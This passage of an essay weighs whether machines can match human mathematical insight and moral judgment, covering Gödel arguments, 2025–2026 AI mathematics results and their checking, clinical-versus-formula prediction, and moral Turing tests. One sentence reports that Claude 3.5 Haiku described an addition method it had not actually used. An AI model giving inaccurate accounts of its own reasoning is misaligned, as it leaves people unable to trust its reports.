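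A question can also expose a machine because the machine performs too well. In the 1995 discussion, the programmer Robert Hyatt recalled challenging a colleague who claimed that no chess program could pass for a person. The colleague gave him a position, and Hyatt's program Cray Blitz found a forced checkmate in 13 moves after about two seconds. Grandmasters had needed several minutes, so the program's speed proved the colleague's point. A good enough question may distinguish a machine from a person without showing which understands more.

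### Computers that check Gödel's proof

Any test of whether machines can follow the reasoning that Lucas and Penrose rely on should include Gödel's theorem. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. In 1986 Natarajan Shankar used one to check a complete proof of the first incompleteness theorem. In the 2010s Lawrence Paulson used the proof assistant Isabelle to check proofs of both incompleteness theorems.

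Shankar and Paulson's work shows that Gödel's proof consists of exact steps that a computer can verify without any uncomputable insight, which Lucas and Penrose do not deny. The programs did not discover the proof. Gödel had the main idea, and Shankar and Paulson worked out how to divide the argument into steps small enough for the software to accept.

Paulson's proof is about a theory of finite sets, and Isabelle's logic is stronger than that theory. Isabelle can therefore prove that the theory is consistent, and hence that its Gödel sentence is true, which the theory itself cannot prove. Lucas says a person can do the same to a machine. But Isabelle cannot prove the consistency or the Gödel sentence of its own logic, if that logic is consistent. Anyone who claims that people don't share this limit has to show that people can be certain of their own soundness, and no proof assistant can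 settle whether they can.

### Test scores in 2025 and 2026

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025 was about 5 per cent of 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs the test, had revised the collection after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But these corrections could not account for most of the rise.

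ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Penrose's chess puzzles, because its designers chose tasks that are manageable for people and hard for machines. It consists of small game-like environments in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent when the test appeared in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available.

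The standard figure is the fair one for comparing models, but the difference between the two shows that a low score may result from the surrounding software rather than a limit on what the model can work out. Anyone who took March's score of 0.50 per cent as evidence of a permanent limit would have had to give up that view within six months.

### New mathematics, and how far people have checked it

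Solving open problems is better evidence of insight than solving test problems, which have known answers. Early claims that machines have solved open problems deserve caution. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had only found solutions in existing papers that the person who runs a website of Erdős problems had missed.

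Claims made in 2026 are much stronger. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* recounts that an unreleased model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May. The company then presented ten more results on old open problems. Willison (2026) reports that each cost less than $2,000 to find, but that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried without success. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

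On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that each published result took an average of about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro, or the equivalent. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another fourteen. About 42 per cent of the main results have a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Human reviewers will have to check the rest, which will take months or years. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

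Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects errors, some perhaps serious, among the proofs without Lean versions. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The article also reports that Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the release began a new era in mathematics, while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

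Even a proof that passes Lean's check needs a human reader. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The written paper may therefore not explain the proof that Lean checked, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition it had not used.

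A similar question arose in late October, when OpenAI announced three further results. One was a proof, in every dimension, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn a needle. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Even if the disproof is right, NP-hard problems may still have no fast method, because the hypothesis is a stronger claim than that. The third was a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles, has a sound mathematical basis.

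OpenAI gave the Yang-Mills proof to five outside physicists. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid, but people had to decide whether it proved what OpenAI had announced. The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak, so the physicists devised stronger tests, which OpenAI's material passed. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they do not claim to fully understand the 1,147 pages of written proof. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem statement explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof. A Lean check cannot answer his objection, because it concerns what OpenAI says the theorem achieves.

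### Whether the results count as insight

The models use far more computation than a person could do by hand, but blind search would not be enough to explain their success, because the number of possible sequences of steps grows as fast as the number of plans the relief coordinator could make. A program that finds a long proof in a few hours must be good at choosing promising steps. That skill is a large part of what mathematicians mean by insight, whether or not the program is conscious.

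The insight might instead belong to the people whose work the models learned from, just as Penrose credited the insight in a computer's stored answers to whoever wrote them. Some evidence supports this. The Yang-Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Douglas and colleagues say that OpenAI did not properly credit the earlier work. Two mathematicians also allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas on the Navier-Stokes problem, which the company denies. But a solution that nobody had found before cannot be a stored answer. Human mathematicians also learn most of their methods from others, and we still credit them with insight when they use those methods to prove something new.

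The unreadable papers are a better reason for doubt. We expect someone who understands a proof to be able to explain its main idea, and some of these manuscripts apparently lack such an explanation. But others don't have this problem, and many human experts write badly too. The evidence would be stronger if mathematicians questioned the model about its proofs and found that it could not identify which steps mattered or what would happen if an assumption changed. This is the kind of sensitive questioning Penrose had in mind.

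The record is already strong evidence against the claim that research-level insight is beyond algorithms in practice. A model that runs on a digital computer is an algorithm, so if it produces a correct new proof, some algorithm can find that proof. A failure doesn't show that every algorithm would fail. Deep Thought's mistake showed that one program could not recognise a fortress, and programmers soon described others that could.

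The results also weaken Penrose's argument that natural selection favoured an uncomputable ability to understand. If algorithms can solve many abstract mathematical problems, such an ability is not needed to explain how people solve them.

### Whether a finite test could refute the claim in principle

Penrose's central claim is about an idealised mathematician, who has as much time as she needs and corrects all her mistakes. It is compatible with everything OpenAI's models have done. All the proofs that Lean has accepted belong to a single formal system, apart from any that add assumptions. Nobody in the debate denies that a machine could, given time, list every theorem of such a system. The Gödel argument is about whether people can go beyond every such system, and proving more theorems inside one does not test that.

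A tester could instead ask a machine about statements that its formal system cannot prove. Most language models will say that the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, but saying so takes no mathematical insight. Lucas pointed out that a machine that adds consistency statements to its axioms is still following a rule. To refute Penrose, someone would have to show that a machine agrees with the idealised mathematician about every program that never stops. There are infinitely many such programs, and testers can compare the machine only with real mathematicians.

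Suppose a machine and a mathematician have agreed on a million questions about whether particular programs stop. They might agree on all later questions too, in which case an algorithm can do everything she can. Or she might, from the next question on, recognise every program that never stops, which no algorithm can do. Both possibilities fit the million answers equally well, and a billion answers would not distinguish them either. For the same reason, no finite test could prove Penrose right. The title of Glymour and Kelly's (1990) commentary on him, *Why you'll never know whether Roger Penrose is a computer*, is correct as far as finite tests go.

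Penrose has a good argument that evidence can still bear on his claim. Astronomers have only a finite number of observations of the planets, and infinitely many theories fit them, yet we still count them as evidence about gravity. He compares computability with determinism. No single experiment could show that the world is deterministic, but physicists can test a theory in other ways and then work out mathematically whether it is deterministic. In the same way, a well-tested theory of the brain might turn out to be uncomputable. Penrose admits that nobody has found such a theory.

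Even if such a theory were true, we might not be able to tell from what people say. Maudlin imagines a super-mathematician who checks every whole number, one by one, to see whether it is the sum of four squares, and finishes the infinite task. No Turing machine could finish those checks, but a computer can give the same answer by using Lagrange's proof. By contrast, a well-tested, computable theory of the brain would refute Penrose's claims about physics, though not his claim about the idealised mathematician.

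Penrose's prediction about questioning could be tested if he gave it a deadline. For example, a group of mathematicians might have a year to distinguish a machine from a human colleague by its failures of understanding. Even if they succeeded, a better program might pass later. If they failed, Penrose could still say that their questions were not sensitive enough, but that reply would become less convincing with every test a machine passed.

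## How machines and people compare in clinical and moral judgment

A proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid, no matter who or what produced it. No such check exists for judgments about people in general, but some of these judgments are predictions, which we can compare with what later happens. Since the 1950s psychologists have compared the predictions of experienced professionals with those of simple formulas. These comparisons test the idea that experts see things in a case that no rule captures.

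### Clinicians and formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl opened the debate in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A clinician can predict what a patient will do by thinking over the patient's test scores and life history, perhaps discussing them with colleagues, and forming an impression. Or someone can put the facts into a formula, which always gives the same answer for the same facts. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two methods on outcomes such as academic success and violence. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

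The largest later review reached a similar result. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies, most of them from psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate, and a clerk can apply one in a minute.

### Why crude formulas do well

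Such a formula usually doesn't need carefully calculated weights, as Dawes showed in 1979 in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He wanted to predict how the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate its graduate students. His formula gave equal weight to a student's score on a standard entrance test, undergraduate grades and how selective the student's previous college was.

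The features must be on a common scale before they are added. Suppose applicants' test scores average 650 with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of 70, and their grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. An applicant with a test score of 750 and grades of 3.3 is 1.43 standard deviations above average on the test and 1 below on grades, for a total of 0.43. Another with 680 and 3.7 is 0.43 above on the test and 1 above on grades, for a total of 1.43. If their colleges were equally selective, the formula ranks the second applicant higher.

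The table shows how well several methods did in four of the comparisons Dawes reports. The figures are correlations, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Prediction and judges | Average judge | Formula imitating the judge | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past cases, tried on new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis: 29 clinical psychologists | .28 | .31 | .34 | .46 |
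| Students' grades: 80 graduate students in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades: 41 graduate students in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings: Oregon admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .48 | .38 |

The committee's score of .19 is less reliable than the rest, because Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison. But the same pattern appears in the larger studies. Equal weights beat the average judge in every row and the fitted weights in three of the four.

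Equal weights do well partly because changing the weights makes less difference than people expect. Suppose two features, X and Y, are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. One formula computes X + 2Y, and another computes 2X + Y. Each total has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4, so the correlation between them is 4/5 = .80. The two formulas therefore rank most people similarly, even though each gives double weight to a different feature. Fitted weights are better in principle, but with few past cases they also fit accidents of the sample. Dawes says fitted weights may need 15 or 20 cases per feature to outdo equal weights on new cases.

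Lewis Goldberg built a formula to imitate each of the 29 psychologists, using the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's verdicts. For 26 of the 29, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist. It used no information that the psychologist lacked, but it applied the same policy every time, whereas people often give different verdicts on the same facts. Dawes found that formulas with random weights did about as well as the imitations, as long as each feature counted in the right direction. The judges' skill therefore seems to lie in knowing which features matter and in which direction they count.

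In one study, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did. Dawes concluded that people are good at selecting and coding information but bad at combining it. The doctors' skill at selecting and coding was essential, because the formula could not have found those features without them.

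Dawes's formulas work when each feature counts in the same direction whatever the other features are. Pleasure does not meet this condition if it usually counts in favor of an act but counts against a cruel one. A formula that predicts students' grades well might therefore do badly at moral assessment, unless someone had already coded each pleasure as cruel or innocent.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known example in the clinicians' favour. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody would stick with the formula, even though broken legs are too rare to appear in the data behind it. Clinicians can reply to the statistical studies that they treat individual patients, any of whom may have some rare but important circumstance that the formula leaves out.

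This is right, but it doesn't follow that people who can overrule a formula will do better than the formula alone. Suppose a formula for yes-or-no predictions is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a clinician reverses ten of its verdicts. If she chooses the ten at random, she will on average correct two mistakes and make eight new ones. To improve on the formula, she has to find cases in which it is more likely wrong than right, though it is wrong in only a fifth of cases overall. Meehl and others later concluded that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula saw too many exceptions. A broken leg is a good reason to depart from the formula because it is an obvious fact with an obvious effect. Most details that make a patient seem special are not obvious facts, and their effects aren't obvious either.

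Clinicians also objected that the studies used the wrong experts or predicted the wrong things. Dawes answered that clinicians had had 25 years to produce better experts and hadn't. One hospital he knew of stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, though nobody had ever found a clinician who did better. But his claim covers only comparisons in which people and formulas use "the same codable input variables". A nurse at the bedside has uncoded information that she could not have used in these studies.

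### When to trust intuition

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein approached this question from opposite sides. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do, but the training school's results showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. Klein studied how fire commanders make decisions. He expected them to compare at least two plans, but found that they usually thought of only one, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if they foresaw no problems. The plan was usually good. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they wrote a joint article in 2009, but they agreed on most points.

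They concluded that an intuition deserves trust if two conditions hold. The situation must contain valid cues, signs reliably connected with what will happen or what would work. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and the care of sick infants meet both conditions well enough. Nurses in one intensive care unit for newborns could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests did, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues. Some were not in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Other nurses then learned to use the cues.

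This example counts against both sides in the older dispute about tacit skill. The nurses knew more than they could explain and more than the textbooks contained, so the written rules were incomplete. But their knowledge came from cues that other people could find and teach. Kahneman and Klein accept Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", which is close to the view that intuition is computation below the level of stated rules.

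Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was sure he could tell which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. His predictions came true, and every success made him more confident. Kahneman and Klein also stress that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people cannot reliably tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill. An earlier review found that experienced clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and court judges, among others, performed poorly.

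### Whether moral judgment meets the conditions

Some of what a good person knows does meet the conditions. A nurse soon finds out whether a joke has upset a patient or whether a relative wanted to be left alone. She gets this feedback many times a day, so there is good reason to trust what she has learned from it.

The results of her decision may not show whether it was right. If she lets the dying man's daughter stay after eight, she may see that the daughter is grateful and that the man in the next bed sleeps badly, but she cannot tell from either whether it was fair to bend the rule for one family. A doctor who keeps bad news from frightened patients sees them stay calm and takes this as proof that he was right. The patients who would have wanted the truth never find out that he withheld it, so they cannot complain. Much as in the typhoid ward, the doctor's policy produces the evidence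 in its favour.

McDowell could reply that people do get moral feedback, from parents, teachers and friends who correct them. This is how children learn what is cruel. But such correction teaches a child to judge as the people around her do. Children in slave-owning families also received prompt and clear correction, and they learned from it. Moral experience may guarantee only skill at predicting what one's community will approve of.

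Professional training does not obviously improve moral judgment. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which philosophers read a set of moral dilemmas affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. A philosopher's verdict on whether one may push a man off a bridge to save five others should not depend on which case she read before it. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for someone to be an expert in one part of a job and not in another. A philosopher may be very good at finding flaws in arguments but no better than other people at deciding what to do.

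The shortage of feedback is just as serious for algorithms. Kahneman and Klein list a reliable and measurable criterion among the conditions for building a formula, meaning a fact that shows whether each prediction was right. Goldberg could check predictions against later diagnoses, but a builder of moral machines can check them only against more human verdicts.

Dawes argued that when there is no measurable criterion, we can give features equal weights, provided we know which ones matter and in which direction. He describes Denver's choice of new police ammunition in the 1970s. The police wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker, and civil liberties groups objected to the injuries it would cause. Two researchers asked the policymakers what mattered to them, and had ballistics experts rate each bullet for its power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders.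 Because the policymakers could not agree on weights, the researchers weighted the three equally. The highest-scoring bullet stopped attackers more effectively than the old one and was less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it.

The method usefully separated a moral question from a technical one that people had confused with it. But the new bullet was better than the old one on every count, so any positive weights would have favoured it. If one option were safer for bystanders and the other for police officers, equal weighting would itself be a moral decision, and the Denver case did not test whether such a decision was right.

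### The moral Turing test

In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser looked for a way to assess moral machines that did not depend on agreement about ethical theory. They adapted Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Their version, the moral Turing test, restricts the conversation to morality. A machine passes if interrogators cannot identify it more often than chance.

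Allen and his colleagues saw problems with their own proposal. A conversation tests what a machine can say about right and wrong rather than what it does. An interrogator might also recognise a machine because it behaves better than people do, which would be an odd reason to fail it. They therefore described a comparative version. The interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of what a person and a machine did in morally important situations, with clues to their identity removed, and picks which of the two acted less morally. The machine passes if the interrogator picks the person at least as often.

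Even this test sets a low standard, as they recognised. A machine could pass by being no worse than an average person, and we may want more from a machine. It could also do something terrible now and then and still score better overall. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 that any test based on imitation rewards deception, and that engineers should instead verify how a system reasons and how it will act in new situations. Bohn's *The Moral Turing Test* defends the test, and philosophers were still arguing about it in 2025.

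### Delphi

Delphi, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, was the first large attempt to train a machine on everyday moral verdicts. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) started with a neural language model that could already answer common-sense questions and trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments of everyday situations, compiled from several collections of crowdworkers' answers. A user typed a description of an act, and Delphi returned a short verdict.

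On situations from the same collection that it had not seen in training, Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers 92.8 per cent of the time. GPT-3, the best-known language model of the period, agreed with them 60.2 per cent of the time. The comparison mostly shows how much Delphi gained from its special training, which GPT-3 had not had.

Delphi was good at adjusting its judgments when a few words changed a case. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Throwing a ball was fine, throwing a metal ball was dangerous, and throwing a meatball was rude, though nobody had written a rule about meatballs. Critics of explicit rules had long held that machines lacked this sensitivity to detail.

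Members of the public soon found that Delphi could make serious mistakes. When someone asked whether to commit genocide if it made everybody happy, Delphi approved. A plausible explanation is that Delphi had learned to rate an act as more acceptable when its description mentioned making people happy, because such acts usually are. If so, the same ability produced both the right answer about the bear and the wrong answer about genocide. Any child would see that genocide does not make everybody happy, but Delphi had learned from the wording of verdicts and could produce one without picturing the event.

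Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that Delphi was inconsistent and had pervasive biases. Their 2025 journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* describes Delphi more narrowly, as a system that predicts the moral judgments of people in the United States, and notes its limited awareness of other cultures. It also explores combining learned verdicts with explicit constraints. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought we must sometimes revise a moral theory to fit common moral opinion and sometimes reject the opinion because it is unjust.

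Delphi's makers called it descriptive, meaning that it reports what people think rather than prescribing what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a model that issues moral judgments cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. The objection is convincing, because a user who types in a plan and reads "It's wrong" has received a verdict. A descriptive answer would be "Most of the American crowdworkers would call this wrong," and the user might then ask whether the crowdworkers were right.

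### Answers that people prefer

More recent experiments use general-purpose language models, which can explain a verdict at length. In 2024 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues published a modified moral Turing test in *Scientific Reports*. A representative sample of 299 adults in the United States read pairs of short passages that explained whether an act was wrong and why. A person wrote one passage in each pair and GPT-4 wrote the other, but the participants did not know this at first. They rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. The researchers then told them that a computer had written one passage in each pair, and participants identified it more often than they would have by guessing.

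GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, possibly because its answers were too good, as Cray Blitz's chess was. But the human passages came from university students, who had little reason to polish them. GPT-4's fluent prose may also have raised its ratings for both trustworthiness and intelligence.

In a 2025 paper, also in *Scientific Reports*, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT models with a higher human standard. In one study, 501 Americans preferred moral explanations from GPT-3.5 to those of ordinary Americans. In another, 900 people compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas that readers had sent to The Ethicist, his column in *The New York Times*. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

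Appiah is a distinguished philosopher, so the researchers did not choose a weak opponent. But he writes for newspaper readers, who expect entertainment as well as advice, whereas GPT-4o had only to answer the letter. The raters had not sent the letters, and they never learned what happened to anyone who took the advice, so they had only a strong impression to go on, as Kahneman did at the end of an interview.

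Advice can also change what people approve of. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They showed each participant one of these answers, and participants' own judgments shifted towards it, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most underestimated how much it had influenced them. If an arbitrary answer can persuade people, their agreement is poor evidence that it is right.

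### Wording and reasons in later models

A moral verdict should not depend on the wording of the question, so a test can find moral mistakes without settling what is right. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues applied this idea in a 2025 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, comparing the answers that language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave to moral dilemmas with those of several hundred people. In dilemmas that set the greater good against a moral rule, the models favored inaction more often than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice often reversed when the researchers reworded a question to make "no" mean the opposite choice. People did not show this pattern.

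The bias also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, so anyone who asked one of these models for advice would have received an answer that depended partly on grammar. The researchers compared versions of a model and traced the bias to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, which suggests that it is not a limit on what such networks can learn.

People are also sensitive to wording, though to different kinds. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble, but only 22 per cent did when it was described as leaving 400 to die. A fair comparison has to test both people and machines for the mistakes that each is likely to make, because a machine that is unaffected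 by this framing may still make a mistake because of a "no" that would not mislead a person.

Other researchers now assess models' reasons as well as their verdicts. *MoReBench*, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released in 2025, contains 1,000 moral scenarios. For each one, experts listed points that a good answer should include or avoid, such as whose interests are at stake or what the trade-offs are. The lists contain more than 23,000 points in all. A model can lose marks for ignoring an important consideration even if its recommendation is sensible. Models' scores on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict their scores on *MoReBench*, so rapid progress in mathematics is not by itself evidence of equal progress in ethics.

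A model that lists good moral considerations might only be imitating moral reasoning. Julia Haas and colleagues, in a 2026 *Nature* paper, call this the facsimile problem and propose testing models on cases that look like a familiar wrong but are not one. In one of their examples, a man donates sperm so that his infertile son and the son's partner can have a child. This superficially resembles incest, and a model that only matches patterns may condemn it as such. A model that understood what is wrong with incest would raise different questions, perhaps about what the child should know. The roller coaster case was the same kind of test, for a network that might have mistaken noise for cruelty.

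Most of the models in these experiments are old. Delphi and GPT-3 are several generations behind, and developers have since replaced GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with much stronger systems. Newer models may not make the same mistakes, so it would be wrong to cite Delphi's answer about genocide as evidence of what machines cannot do. But a higher score from a newer model would not settle what the score measures.

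### Agreement, approval and correctness

Delphi's score of 92.8 per cent measures agreement with people, and the ratings in Aharoni's and Dillion's studies measure approval. Neither agreement nor approval is the same as being right, and in ethics we have no separate record of right answers to check the machines' answers against.

A machine's verdicts can have any combination of agreement, approval and correctness. If Delphi had been trained in 1800 on the verdicts of slave owners, it would have scored well on agreement when it said that helping a slave escape was theft, and the people who tested it would have approved. A machine that condemned slavery would have been right but scored badly on both measures. Approval can also differ from agreement, because people may admire the reasoning in a letter of advice while rejecting its conclusion, or accept a conclusion they would never have reached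 alone.

For many questions this matters little. Nearly everyone thinks it wrong to torture someone for fun, and a machine that disagreed would be mistaken if anything in ethics can be a mistake. Testing a machine on easy cases like this can reveal bad judgment, but passing doesn't show that its judgment is good where people need advice, because they ask for advice about the cases on which they disagree.

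Checking for consistency also helps, since a machine that reverses its verdict when only the grammar changes is wrong at least once, but a consistent machine may still be consistently wrong. Goldberg's imitations of the psychologists did better than the psychologists themselves because they removed the variation in the psychologists' judgments. A similar imitation of a nurse's moral verdicts would treat every departure from her usual pattern as noise. Some departures would come from tiredness or a bad mood, but others might come from seeing that the rule should not apply. Goldberg could use later diagnoses to find that the psychologists' departures did more harm than good, but nobody has a similar way to assess the nurse's.

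## Whether a proven limit would rule out useful moral machines

Hospitals, banks and armies already have to decide which tasks to give to machines, and they cannot wait for philosophers to agree on how to assess a moral verdict. If someone proved that machines cannot fully match human judgment, whether these decisions should change would depend on exactly what the proof ruled out.

### If no algorithm is right about everything

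Englert and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for a robot that judges switch software. If a similar proof covered all the moral questions that anyone might put to a machine, every moral machine would fail on at least one of them. Every nurse would presumably fail on at least one too, and hospitals still employ nurses. With or without such a proof, a hospital would have to test a machine before using it, to find out how often it goes wrong on the cases that come up there and how much harm its mistakes do.

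The proof would, however, limit how well a machine can recognise its own mistakes. Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer. If a machine could identify exactly which questions it was about to get wrong, it could reverse those answers and always be right, which the proof rules out. So every machine must either miss some of its mistakes or ask for help with some questions it would have answered correctly. Needless requests for help may be a minor drawback, like the harmless programs a robot guard turns away if it requires a checked proof of safety.

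### If some people surpass every algorithm

Suppose instead that a moral version of the argument from Gödel's theorem succeeded, and that some wise people could answer moral questions that no algorithm can. We would then have a reason to take those questions to wise people, but they may be hard to find, because we get so little feedback on who judges moral questions well. They may also be unavailable when needed, since a nurse who needs advice at four in the morning can only ask a machine or whoever is awake.

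The proof would also have to cover infinitely many questions, since a program can store the answers to any finite list. Someone could therefore accept that a few people surpass every algorithm and still expect a machine to do better than most of us over a working lifetime.

### If good judgment takes too much computation

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen accept a limit of this kind in their book *Moral Machines* (2009). They conclude that programming a machine with a whole ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, is "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". A driverless train that tried to calculate everyone's future welfare would not finish before it reached a junction.

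This rules out one design, but the philosopher Peter Danielson, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, pointed to a less demanding one by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya. They started from the verdicts that people in many different populations share about runaway trolleys. These verdicts fit the principle of double effect, which allows some harms that are a side effect of doing good but not harm used as a means to that good. Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote the principle as a logic program, which can also explain its choices in terms people understand.

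A machine can even have an advantage when time is short. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, imagine a driver who has a split second to choose between hitting a tree, which would kill the person in the car, and hitting a child. They argue that a person can only act on instinct, but a computer might have time to consider the moral factors and so could act better. That is true only if the computer weighs the right considerations in the right way, since a fast calculation based on a bad standard may be worse than instinct.

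### If machines judge well without understanding

In 2021 the philosopher Carissa Véliz compared algorithms to moral zombies, imaginary beings that behave as we do but feel nothing. She argued that nobody who has never felt pain can understand what it means to inflict it, and that a being without feelings cannot value anything or act for moral reasons. If she is right, a machine without feelings is not a moral agent. It may still correctly determine that a patient needs more morphine, because detecting pain does not require feeling it.

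Lack of understanding could also lead a machine to wrong verdicts in unfamiliar cases, as with Graff's robot that would not let a patient buy gluten-free bread. But a machine that makes such mistakes does not judge well, and testers can look for them. The more interesting possibility is a machine that gives good verdicts but still should not make some decisions.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, considers machines that reason competently about morality and respond to moral reasons, and lack only conscious experience. Semler argues that we may still have reason to prefer that a person decide, because some decisions call for more than moral agency, particularly those involving relationships or certain forms of responsibility. An old man may reasonably want his daughter to decide whether he moves into a nursing home, even if a machine would reach the same decision. She could respect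 his wish and still ask the machine for advice.

### Functional morality

Wallach and Allen want engineers to start building moral machines before anyone has settled what machines can understand, because computers already make decisions that affect people. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, describe how Allen drove from Texas to California and tried to buy fuel with a credit card he had not used on the way. The card company's computer refused the purchase as suspicious, and Allen had to phone a person to reactivate the card. That did little harm, but they ask how we would feel if an automated medical system denied a relative a life-saving operation.

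In the book, Wallach and Allen distinguish levels of moral ability. A machine has only operational morality if its designers and users have settled everything morally important in advance, as with the sensor that stops a lift door from closing on someone. A machine has functional morality if it can itself assess some of the harms its actions may cause, or the duties it may neglect, and adjust what it does. Full moral agency would be a further step, which many philosophers think requires consciousness and free will.

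Wallach and Allen aim for functional morality. They think operational morality is not enough for complicated systems, because hundreds of engineers contribute to each one and nobody can foresee how it will respond to every new situation. They also think full agency is unnecessary, because engineers only need to get machines to act "as if they were moral agents". Allen and colleagues add that if clear limits appear in what people can build or manage, engineers should rely less on autonomous machines and more on human intervention. A proven limit would therefore not refute their programme, though it might show where human intervention is needed.

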